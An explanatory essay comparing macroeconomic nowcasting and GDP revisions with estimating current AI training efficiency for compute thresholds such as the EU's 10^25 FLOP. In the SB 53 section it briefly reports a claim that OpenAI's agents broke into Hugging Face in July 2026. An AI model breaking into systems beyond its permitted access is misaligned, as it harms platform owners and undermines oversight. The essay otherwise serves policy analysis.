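# Macroeconomic nowcasting and data revisions as a model for estimating current AI efficiency

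## Why does a compute threshold depend on an estimate of present AI efficiency?

A nowcast is an estimate of the present or very recent value of something that won't be officially or reliably measured until later. Economists at central banks and finance ministries nowcast gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, because the official figure for a quarter appears only after the quarter ends, and statisticians keep revising it afterward. AI regulators face a similar problem. Several laws and proposals apply to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, and people outside the leading companies learn only later how far it has fallen. A regulator who wants a rule to keep covering models with the same abilities therefore has to estimate how efficient training is now from old evidence.

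### What a compute threshold measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has covered, and the operations a chip performs per second to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25 FLOP.

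Researchers have no agreed standard for which computation to count toward a model's training total. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The EU's AI Act also counts later activities meant to improve the model, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so the same model can have two different totals.

Regulators care about compute because it correlates with ability. Pretraining loss falls smoothly and fairly predictably as developers add compute, data and model size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text before the later training stages; Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as measuring how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Practical abilities follow compute less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3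 could do almost no arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A modest error in judging how far along a model is can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about whether it has a particular skill.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a reporting duty or a ban. Before a training run starts, its developer can estimate how much compute it will use, but nobody can estimate the finished model's abilities. An inspector can check the compute figure afterward. Universities and small companies stay far below the threshold, so the rule doesn't apply to them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute is only a rough guide to danger.

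The trouble is that compute is an input, and developers keep learning to do more with it. They find better model designs and training procedures, and they make better use of data. Training efficiency is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen since a reference date. If some capability took 10^25 FLOP at the reference date and takes 10^24 today, training efficiency is 10. Multiplying by this factor puts runs of different dates on one scale, called effective compute:

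effective compute = training compute × training efficiency

A threshold written in FLOP limits training compute but not growth in training efficiency. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and efficiency has risen from 1 at the reference date to 10 now. A developer who stays just under the threshold can now build a model that would have taken almost 10^26 FLOP at the reference date. A model that only just reached the threshold at the reference date now takes 10^24 FLOP to reproduce, which is well below the threshold. To keep covering that model, the regulator would have to divide the original threshold by current training efficiency.

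A single efficiency factor is a simplification, because the gain from an innovation can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help more in large runs than in small ones. In his invented example, one change in model design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. An efficiency figure measured on small experiments may therefore be wrong for the large runs that a threshold is meant to cover, even if the figure is up to date.

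### How far an old estimate puts the threshold out

Let training efficiency grow by a factor g each year, and let the last sound estimate be L years old. The regulator divides the threshold by efficiency as it was L years ago. Since then efficiency has grown by g, L times over. The threshold is therefore too high by a factor of

g^L

If the lag is 18 months, then L = 1.5. The threshold is then too high by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2, if efficiency triples each year, and by a factor of 6^1.5, or about 14.7, if it grows sixfold. A regulator who believes the right threshold is 10^25 FLOP should have set it at about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the first case and 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP in the second.

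Both values of g are round numbers chosen for illustration. Published estimates of the real rate disagree, and some have changed a good deal. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms give a gain equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, g is about 2.5 and the error over 18 months is exactly a factor of 4.

Doubt about g matters more the longer the lag:

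| Age of the last sound estimate | Error if g = 3 | Error if g = 6 | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times | 2 times |
| 18 months | 5.2 times | 14.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 36 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 216 times | 8 times |

The last column matters most to a regulator who tries to correct for the lag by carrying an old estimate forward at an assumed growth rate. If the assumed rate is right, the error disappears. If the regulator assumes that g is 3 and it is actually 6, the estimate is still off by a factor of 2^L. That is a factor of 1.4 after six months, which a cautious margin could absorb, but a factor of 8 after three years. Smaller mistakes also compound, so a value of g that is 10 percent too low leaves an error of about 5 percent after six months and 37 percent after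 three years.

The growth rate may also change during the lag, and evidence from before the lag cannot show that change. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said that progress may speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In that case, a regulator would be extrapolating from years of slower progress.

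### The thresholds in law and in proposals

The best-known threshold in force is in *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's enforcement powers over such models took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The same article directs the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress, including better algorithms, makes that necessary. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

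California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. It is set by SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Anthropic supported the bill and called 10^26 a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead, as IT之家 reported. McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold on its own misses some capable models. He gave the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, an incident he said fell outside regulation that relied on that threshold alone.

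The strictest of the three thresholds comes from a draft treaty that no government has adopted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. They wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP suggested in other treaty proposals.

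The tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equals about two years of efficiency progress at g = 3, or fifteen months at g = 6, so the date a threshold was set can matter as much as its value. Bertuzzi traces the European figure to 2023. If it was meant to catch the abilities that 10^25 FLOP made possible then, and nobody has adjusted it since, L is now about three years. The equivalent threshold today would be roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP at g = 3 and 5 × 10^22 at g = 6. These numbers are rough, because they assume a constant growth rate and the same gain at every scale. Even so, a regulator relying on them would have to choose between thresholds that differ by a factor of eight, depending on g.

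MIRI's draft leaves even less room for efficiency to grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times their proposed limit. A developer could match that model within the limit once efficiency had grown fourfold, which takes about fifteen months at g = 3 and about nine months at g = 6. Both periods have already passed. Scher and colleagues expected models trained at the limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement took effect. Besides limiting large training runs, they proposed restricting research on better algorithms to try to lower g.

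An agency with a small staff also has good reason to want a higher threshold, because developers have been using more compute each year and a fixed threshold catches more and more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would grow from about 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to cope with the numbers or raise the threshold. For the European threshold, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

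Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the few largest training runs, it should rise as those runs grow, and training efficiency hardly matters. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, by their median forecast. If the threshold is meant to mark a dangerous level of ability, it should fall as efficiency grows, however many models it catches, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is no safer when a hundred others can do the same. Only this second purpose requires an estimate of efficiency, and it is the one that matters for a ban like MIRI's.

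The US debate over a compute threshold is partly a dispute about how much compute current models use. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs would burden small developers. He said the leading models used roughly 10^27, about a hundred times the cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Days later Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10^26, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Both statements could be true if a few very large models use far more compute than the rest. But companies usually keep these figures secret, and legislators had no good way to check them before Anthropic's disclosure.

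### The economic parallel

Central banks have long had to make decisions with this sort of ignorance about the present. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it for years. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year and cannot postpone them until the revisions are finished. When it meets in mid-March, it has no official GDP figure for the current quarter. Its latest figure covers the last quarter of the previous year and is still provisional.

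The Economics Observatory, a British site on which economists explain their research, describes nowcasting as the use of information that arrives early and often to estimate a figure that arrives late. Business surveys, financial prices and monthly spending data, for example, help economists estimate a quarter's GDP before the official figure exists. Some quantities that matter to a central bank never get an official figure. One is the output gap, the difference between actual output and the output an economy can sustain without rising inflation. It is a latent variable, meaning that economists can't observe it directly and have to infer it from indicators.

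Estimates of training efficiency, like those of GDP, become clearer with time, as companies publish results and researchers reconstruct how much compute older models took to train. But like the output gap, training efficiency can't be measured directly, because it depends on which capability one holds fixed and how one measures that capability. A regulator who leaves a threshold unchanged until better data arrive is still making a decision, as is a central banker who leaves interest rates unchanged.

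The Economics Observatory describes a British project on the distribution of income whose main survey appears, on average, 18 months late. The researchers estimate the current distribution with a statistical model that links the survey to figures for the whole economy, which come out sooner. A regulator would want to do something similar with old measurements of AI efficiency and newer, less direct signs of progress.

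Training efficiency changes much faster than GDP, though. Over eighteen months, an economy that grows by 2 percent a year becomes about 3 percent larger, while the same formula gives a 5.2-fold increase in training efficiency at g = 3. Even 3 percent matters to a central banker, because output gaps are often no bigger than that. Still, an eighteen-month-old figure is a reasonable first guess for current GDP but not for current training efficiency. Economists also have a statistical office that collects returns from firms on a fixed timetable and publishes its corrections. No such office exists for training efficiency, and the firms that know most have commercial reasons to disclose little.

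The analogy is a proposal, not an established method of AI regulation. Central banks have methods for estimating the present from partial data, learning from past revisions, and setting policy knowing that the figures will change. Which of these practices would also work for AI efficiency, which outsiders measure later and less accurately than GDP?

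## How do central banks estimate GDP before it is published?

On December 1, 2026, with a month of the quarter left, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page estimated US GDP growth in the fourth quarter at 3.1 percent. The Atlanta Fed is one of the Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks, and GDPNow is its statistical model. The 3.1 percent is an annualized rate, meaning how much the economy would grow in a year at the quarter's pace. US statisticians normally report quarterly growth this way.

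### The ragged edge

The data available to a forecaster depend on the day. By March 21, 2025, the Philadelphia Fed had published its March survey of manufacturers, but the latest employment figures were for February and the latest trade figures for January:

| Indicator | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia survey of manufacturers | available | available | available |
| Employment | available | available | – |
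| Industrial production | available | available | – |
| Consumer spending | available | – | – |
| Foreign trade | available | – | – |

Economists call this uneven boundary the ragged edge, or the jagged edge. Deleting everything after January would leave a complete table, but it would discard the only figures about February and March. Forecasters also have to estimate quarterly GDP from indicators that are mostly monthly.

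Forecasters traditionally combined their own judgment with bridge equations, which link one or a few monthly series to quarterly GDP. Giannone, Reichlin and Small's *Nowcasting* (2007) presented a model that could use about 200 US series at once, even when some lacked data for the most recent months. Those series came out in 35 separate releases a month, and the model could produce a new nowcast after each one.

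### Dynamic factor models

Two hundred series are too many for an ordinary regression, because the data ran from 1982 to early 2005 and so included fewer than a hundred quarterly GDP figures. But economic series tend to rise and fall together, and a dynamic factor model assumes that a few latent variables, called factors, drive these shared movements. Giannone and colleagues used two factors, but the equations are easiest to read with one.

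The observation equation links each indicator to the factor:

xᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢFₜ + ξᵢₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the value of indicator i in month t, μᵢ is the indicator's average, and Fₜ is the factor in that month. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly the indicator responds to the factor. The term ξᵢₜ contains everything specific to the indicator, such as sampling error or the effect of a strike at one carmaker.

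The state equation describes how the factor changes from one month to the next:

Fₜ = AFₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The shock uₜ is the unpredictable part. If A is 0.8 and the factor is 1 above its average this month, the best guess for next month is 0.8 above average. The model uses this equation to estimate the factor in months that have no data yet. A regression then converts the factor into an estimate of GDP growth for the quarter.

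Giannone and colleagues estimated the model in two steps. They first cut the data back to the last month for which every series had a figure. They extracted the common movements in this complete table with principal components, a standard way of condensing many correlated series into a few, and estimated the parameters by regression. They then put the recent figures back and estimated the factors month by month with a Kalman smoother, a version of the Kalman filter that also uses later figures to improve the estimates for earlier months. For each missing figure, they set the variance of ξ to infinity. The smoother gives noisier observations less weight, so it gives a missing one no weight.

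The New York Fed has used a dynamic factor model since 2016. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which uses 35 data series. One factor affects all the series, while others affect only certain groups, such as surveys or labor data. The observation equation also includes a slowly changing trend for long-run growth. The New York Fed updates the nowcast every Friday and gives ranges that should contain the official figure with 50 percent and 68 percent probability.

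### The Kalman update

Suppose the current nowcast is 2.0 percent growth, with a variance (the expected squared error) of 1, which means a typical error of about one percentage point. A new survey, taken alone, implies growth of 3.0 percent. Similar surveys have been rather unreliable, with a noise variance of 3.

The filter first computes a weight for the survey, called the gain:

gain = nowcast variance / (nowcast variance + noise variance) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25

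It then moves the nowcast by that fraction of the gap:

new nowcast = 2.0 + 0.25 × (3.0 − 2.0) = 2.25 percent

The new variance is (1 − 0.25) × 1 = 0.75, so the nowcast is somewhat more certain than before. If the survey's noise variance had been 1, the gain would have been 0.5 and the new nowcast 2.5 percent.

A second survey with the same noise variance, and with errors unrelated to the first survey's, would get a gain of only 0.75 / 3.75 = 0.2, because the first survey has already made the nowcast more certain. If the second survey repeated the first survey's errors, it would add no information.

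Uncertainty grows again when the filter moves on to a new month. Suppose A is 0.8 and the monthly shocks have a variance of 0.5. The variance of the estimate's error then rises from 0.75 to 0.8² × 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.98. Without new data it would keep rising toward about 1.4, so the next indicator to arrive would get a larger gain and the old estimate would get less weight. The full models make the same calculation for all series and factors together, using matrices instead of single numbers.

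How much a data release improves a nowcast depends on what earlier releases have shown. Giannone and colleagues found that industrial production, although it measures output directly, did little to reduce the uncertainty of their nowcast because it arrived after other series had provided much the same information. In their main analysis, the largest reduction in uncertainty came from a group of releases that included the Philadelphia survey, which is the first release to cover the current month.

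### Tracing a change to a data release

In the worked example, the nowcast rose by 0.25 points because growth implied by the survey was 1 point higher than expected and the survey had a weight of 0.25. The same sum explains changes in a large model:

change in nowcast = weight × (published figure − figure the model predicted)

A data release moves the nowcast only if it differs from what the model predicted. A good employment report lowers the nowcast if the model had predicted a better one. Each week the New York Fed adds up these effects by category to show why the nowcast moved. On January 20, 2023, for instance, it fell because retail sales and industrial production were weaker than predicted.

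The nowcast also changes when agencies revise their old figures and when economists re-estimate the model's parameters. Almuzara and colleagues calculated that data revisions accounted for 11 percent of the nowcast's movement in 2014–2016, and changes to parameters and to the treatment of outliers for about 7 percent. By 2021–2022, the share from parameters and outliers had risen to 19 percent.

### GDPNow

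GDP equals consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Patrick Higgins, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, designed the GDPNow model around this sum, which the New York Fed's model doesn't impose. GDPNow splits GDP into 13 components, forecasts each one, and combines them with the same weighting method that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses for the official figure (Higgins, 2014).

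For each component, GDPNow starts with the monthly data that the BEA itself will use. A dynamic factor model fills in the months that are still missing. A bridge equation then turns the monthly data into a growth rate for the component. Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, gives the equation for business structures other than mines and wells:

growth of investment in structures = 0.95 + 0.97 × growth of construction spending, adjusted for inflation

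If construction spending grows at 4 percent, the forecast for this component is about 4.8 percent. The two series have had a correlation of 0.97 since 1985, so the forecast is usually accurate once the construction figures are out. Forecast errors also have little effect on total GDP, because all business structures together make up only about 3 percent of it. An error of 10 points in their growth rate would change GDP growth by about 0.3 points.

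Other components have much poorer monthly data. For intellectual property products, such as software and research, GDPNow relies on employment in related industries. The model therefore makes a second forecast from past quarterly figures alone and averages it with the monthly-based forecast, using weights that depend on past accuracy. The monthly data generally get more weight as more months arrive, according to slides from TABE's 2021 webinar for business economists, *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic*. In one of Higgins's examples, the monthly data implied that inventories would add 0.3 points to GDP growth, while the quarterly method implied 1.0 point. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the model used 0.4 points.

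A single release can affect many components of GDP by changing the forecasts for months that lack data. On September 2, 2025, a survey of manufacturers provided GDPNow's first reading of the factor for August, which was well below the model's prediction. That lowered the forecasts for August data that agencies had not yet published. Partly for this reason, GDPNow's growth estimate fell from 3.5 to 3.0 percent that day.

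*Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model* (O'Keeffe and Petrova, 2025) compares the New York Fed's factor model with GDPNow. The factor model can raise its GDP estimate when imports rise unexpectedly, because imports tend to grow with the economy, even though they are subtracted when GDP is calculated. GDPNow subtracts imports correctly, but because it forecasts the components with separate methods, it doesn't produce one consistent range of uncertainty for the total. The paper's hybrid model estimates all the components in a factor model and then adds them up. Over a long historical sample, its typical error was 15 percent smaller than that of the New York Fed's model.

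### How accurate the nowcasts are

Forecasters usually judge a nowcast against the first official estimate, even though the BEA later revises it. The Atlanta Fed reports that GDPNow's final nowcast before that estimate was off by an average of 0.77 percentage points from the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025, a period that includes the pandemic. *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (Higgins 2025) reports an average error of 0.51 points for 2014–2019 and 0.65 points from 2021 to early 2025. When growth is around 2 percent, a central bank can still tell a slowdown from a boom with an error of half a point, but not a good quarter from a fairly good one. Larger errors are fairly common. For the first quarter of 2026, the first official estimate was 2.0 percent, 0.8 points above the Atlanta Fed's final nowcast.

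Nowcasts normally improve as the quarter goes on. Almuzara and colleagues ran the New York Fed's current model on past data as they had stood at the time, and compared the results with the first official estimates. Square roots of the mean squared errors they report give the typical error in percentage points:

| Time before the first official estimate | 2006 to 2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
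| Two months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One month | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| One day | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, two months of extra data removed about a quarter of the error. Afterward the errors were about twice as large, and the last month of data didn't help. That second period has only ten quarters, so a few with large errors strongly affect the result.

Early in a quarter, a nowcast may be less accurate than assuming that GDP always grows at its average rate. Giannone and colleagues compared the two over 1995–2004, and their factor model did worse during the first month of the quarter. It became more accurate only at the start of the second month, when the employment report gave the first hard data on the current quarter. They ran this test with revised data because they didn't have the original figures for every series.

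Professional forecasters, who can use judgment as well as models, do about as well as GDPNow. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and Then* (2016) reports that GDPNow's average error between 2011 and 2016 was 0.56 points, against 0.60 for the consensus in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. Before the pandemic, professionals were somewhat more accurate two and a half months ahead of the official estimate, but GDPNow was about as accurate in the final month.

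More recent figures seem to favor the model. Across most quarters from 2021 to mid-2025, GDPNow's error 20 days before the official estimate averaged 0.62 points, compared with 1.12 for Blue Chip, a survey of about 50 forecasters. Higgins attributes some of this difference to luck, because the model's errors for consumption, trade and inventories were about as large as the forecasters' but happened to cancel out more often. The Atlanta Fed doesn't claim that its model beats professional forecasters.

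### Which refinements help

Economists have added many features to factor models since 2008, usually testing one at a time against a single older model. *Bells and Whistles of Nowcasting Models* (García-Albán and González-Astudillo, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, tested every combination of four features, using 25 US series. This produced 16 models, so each feature could be judged on eight pairs of models that differed only in that feature. The test covered the 40 quarters from 2015 to 2024.

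The most helpful feature lets each series respond to the factor with its own timing, so leading indicators can move before the rest of the economy and lagging ones after it. It cut the squared error by an average of 16.8 percent and improved the predicted range of outcomes by 7.6 percent on a standard score.

Letting the size of shocks vary over time improved the range in some periods but didn't consistently improve the nowcast itself. Letting the long-run growth rate change cut the squared error by 13.3 percent, though that estimate is very uncertain, but made the model 3 to 4 percent worse at predicting how bad a bad quarter could be.

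The last feature, a special adjustment for outliers, improved neither the nowcast nor the overall range. This is surprising because economists had added such adjustments largely in response to the extreme data of 2020. But there were too few pandemic quarters to infer much from the test about the next crisis.

### The 2020 failure

The New York Fed's current model includes varying shocks, an outlier adjustment, and a factor that is active only from March to September 2020. Its designers therefore knew about the pandemic when they built it. Even so, when they ran it on the data as they had arrived in 2020, its nowcast for the second quarter was badly wrong.

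The nowcast stood at −2.2 percent on April 3. Two weeks later, after two very weak manufacturing surveys, it was −16.4 percent. In early May, the April employment figures showed a far larger fall in jobs than the model had predicted, and the nowcast dropped to −143.1 percent. An economy can't shrink by more than 100 percent, but a linear model has no such limit. It multiplies a surprise by a weight, even when the surprise is far larger than any in the data used to estimate that weight.

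By the end of July the nowcast had recovered to about −36 percent, and the first official estimate was −32.9 percent. An error of three or four points is small beside a fall of that size. The stated uncertainty was a worse problem, because the final range, which should have had a 68 percent chance of containing the official figure, was only 2.8 points wide and did not contain it. For the third quarter, the final nowcast was 24.9 percent, with a range 2.7 points wide, and the first official estimate was 33.1 percent.

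The New York Fed suspended publication in September 2021 and resumed it two years later with the new model. GDPNow stayed online, but *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic* (Higgins and McTier, 2022) found that its average error rose from about 0.5 points before the pandemic to 1.9 points from its start to early 2022. The economists in the *Wall Street Journal* survey did little better, with an average error of 1.7 points, so judgment evidently didn't solve the problem either.

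The trouble was partly that different components of GDP had become hard to predict. Spending on services, which makes up about 45 percent of GDP, had been so steady that it was one of the smaller sources of error, but during the pandemic it became one of the largest. The huge swings of 2020 also distorted GDPNow's later forecasts of state and local government spending, until the Atlanta Fed changed the model.

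### Gold imports in 2025

GDP measures domestic production, so it excludes goods made abroad. If a household buys an imported television, the purchase adds to consumption and the import subtracts the same amount, leaving GDP unchanged. In early 2025, a surge of imports had no matching purchase in the data because owners were moving gold from foreign vaults to the United States before possible tariffs. Gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January, an increase that accounted for 60 percent of the rise in the goods trade deficit. The BEA leaves such gold out of the imports it uses for GDP, but GDPNow counted it as an ordinary import.

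On February 28, GDPNow's nowcast for the first quarter fell from 2.3 percent to −1.5 percent (Pendered 2025, *GDPNow*). Higgins suspected gold was the cause, but the advance trade report published that day included gold bars in a broad category, industrial supplies and materials, and didn't show them separately. Swiss customs data, often published a week or more before the advance report, showed gold exports to the United States of $17.2 billion in January, up from under $400 million a month a year earlier (Higgins 2025, *The Switch*). GDPNow didn't use those figures because they came from outside the US government.

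The full trade report appeared on March 6, and the Atlanta Fed began publishing a second version of GDPNow that left gold out. It had changed the model during a quarter only once before, in 2020. On April 1 the original version reached a low of −3.7 percent, while the gold-adjusted one was at −1.4 percent, according to investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow -3.7% versus -2.8% previously (March 28)* (2025). The gold-adjusted version became the standard model on April 30.

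The first official estimate, published the same day, showed growth of −0.3 percent. The final nowcasts were −2.7 percent for the original version and −1.5 percent for the adjusted one, so removing gold halved the error. Most of the remaining error came from inventories, because companies had stocked up on other goods ahead of the tariffs. GDPNow predicted that inventories would add 0.3 points to growth, but the BEA put the contribution at 2.25 points. Imports, especially of medicines, had jumped, and the usual inventory data didn't show where the goods had gone. BEA staff therefore raised the March inventory figure by judgment, which a model that copies the BEA's formulas can't anticipate.

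The New York Fed's model erred in the opposite direction. On April 18 it still showed 2.58 percent growth, because the surge in imports affected its nowcast only through the common factors. O'Keeffe and Petrova's hybrid showed −3.16 percent on the same day, even though its trade data already excluded gold. They traced about 2 points of its decline to January imports and 1.84 points to weak consumer spending in January. When they assumed that the unexpected imports of December and January had all gone into inventories, and removed their effect, the hybrid's nowcast rose to −0.79 percent. The breakdown by release thus revealed the likely mistake twelve days before the official figure appeared, but it couldn't show how much of the imports had actually gone into inventories. A month after the official figure appeared, the BEA revised it to −0.2 percent.

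## How much are economic figures revised, and can the revisions be predicted?

In the summer of 2022 the US economy appeared to have shrunk for two quarters in a row, a common rule of thumb for a recession. GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 1.6 percent in the first quarter, and the first official estimate for the second quarter showed a fall of 0.9 percent. Two years later the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised the second-quarter figure to a rise of 0.3 percent.

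### The second quarter of 2022

The figure was negative in four releases before a fifth changed its sign:

| Release | Growth, annual rate | What the BEA added |
|---|---|---|
| Advance estimate, July 2022 | −0.9 | partial data, with projections for the gaps |
| Second estimate, August 2022 | −0.6 | fuller monthly and quarterly data |
| Third estimate and annual update, September 2022 | −0.6 | more of the same, and annual data for earlier years |
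| Comprehensive update, September 2023 | −0.6 | new definitions and methods |
| Annual update, September 2024 | +0.3 | annual surveys and tax returns for 2022 |

The first two figures are in FloorDaily's *Q2 GDP Revised Upward Slightly in Second Estimate* (2022), and the third is in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits (Revised)* (2022).

The BEA publishes its advance, second and third estimates about one, two and three months after a quarter ends. For the advance estimate, it lacks some of the data for the quarter's last month, so it extends recent trends to fill the gaps. In the next two estimates, it replaces those projections with actual figures and updates the seasonal factors for some components. A seasonal factor removes a normal yearly pattern, such as heavy shopping in December. Each new December changes the estimate of what is normal,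 so the adjusted figures for past Decembers can change even if nobody finds a mistake in the original sales data.

Each September the BEA revises several past years of data to include sources that take a year or more to compile. The 2024 update added the first full annual surveys of retailers, wholesalers and service firms for 2022, along with that year's tax returns from corporations and small businesses. GDP growth for 2022 rose from 1.9 to 2.5 percent, mostly because households had spent more and businesses had invested more than the earlier data showed. According to BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024), the update changed the direction of GDP in only one of the 20 quarters from 2019 to 2023, the second quarter of 2022. That quarter was open to revision again in September 2026, when the annual update went back to the start of 2021.

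About every five years, a comprehensive update also changes what GDP includes. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, give the example of software. When the BEA began to count business spending on software as investment in the late 1990s, the level and growth rate of GDP both rose. The old figures measured a narrower quantity, so this sort of revision doesn't mean they were wrong.

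### How large the revisions are

A revision is the later figure minus the earlier one. The mean revision shows whether first estimates tend to be too low or too high. Revisions of +1 and −1 average to zero, so economists also report the mean absolute revision, which ignores the sign and would be 1 in this case.

The study by Fixler and colleagues covers 1999 to 2022, and in November 2026 it was still the newest one that BEA listed on its page about revisions. For GDP growth after inflation, in percentage points at an annual rate, it gives:

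| From the advance estimate to the | Mean revision | Mean absolute revision |
|---|---|---|
| second estimate | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| third estimate | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| latest estimate | 0.00 | 1.21 |

Most of the change in GDP growth figures comes after the third estimate, when news coverage has ended. The revisions don't shrink steadily toward zero as the figure ages. Growth before adjustment for inflation moves by an average of 0.34 percentage points between the second and third estimates, 0.75 points at the first annual update, 0.73 at the second and 0.55 at the third.

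These revisions add to the nowcast errors in the previous section. In the years before the pandemic, the New York Fed's last nowcasts before the advance estimate typically missed it by 1.1 points. Revisions from the advance to the latest estimate have a standard deviation of 1.56 points. If the nowcast errors and the revisions are unrelated, the nowcast's typical error against the latest figure is about √(1.1² + 1.56²), or 1.9 points. Even a perfect forecast of the advance estimate would reduce that error by less than a fifth.

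First estimates are more reliable on cruder questions. They show the right direction of change 95 percent of the time, according to BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023). They correctly place growth above, near or below its trend about 78 percent of the time, and that classification is closer to what a central bank needs to know.

An early estimate of GDP growth can be about right for the total but badly wrong for its components. For the first quarter of 2026, the advance estimate was 2.0 percent, the second was 1.6 percent and the third was 2.1 percent. Between the first and third estimates, the growth of consumer spending was revised from 1.6 to 0.4 percent, mainly because households had bought fewer services than the BEA first thought. Imports had also been lower, and trade subtracted 0.4 points from growth instead of 1.3, as Haver Analytics reported. The September update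 then raised total growth to 2.5 percent.

Statistical offices can shrink some revisions by getting data sooner. In 2015 and 2016, the Census Bureau began sending the BEA early figures on trade and inventories in time for the advance estimate. Between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, the mean absolute revision from the advance to the second estimate fell from 1.69 to 0.42 points for exports and from 1.58 to 0.64 for imports. For total GDP before adjusting for inflation, it fell from 0.45 to 0.31, as Fixler and colleagues report. These gains are limited to revisions in the first months, because later revisions draw on sources such as tax returns that companies haven't filed by then.

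The BEA uses revisions to measure the reliability of its GDP estimates, meaning how well successive estimates agree. It can't measure their accuracy because it never observes the true value of GDP. Economists normally use "final" GDP to mean either the latest estimate or the one published a fixed time after the period it covers.

### Vintages and real-time tests

A vintage is the set of figures as it stood on a given date. Laid side by side, the vintages of 2026 look like this:

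| Quarter | April | May | June | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second quarter | – | – | – | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Third quarter | – | – | – | – | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Each column is one vintage, and each row shows how the figure for one quarter changed. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported the jump in the last row on November 25. That jump is unusually large for a single month. Fixler and colleagues compute a 90 percent range of −0.87 to +1.07 points for a revision from the advance to the second estimate.

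An ordinary database keeps only the latest version of each figure and overwrites the earlier ones. Croushore and Stark (2001) reconstructed the earlier versions for the main US series, so that researchers could see the data an economist would have had at a given date. The Philadelphia Fed maintains the collection.

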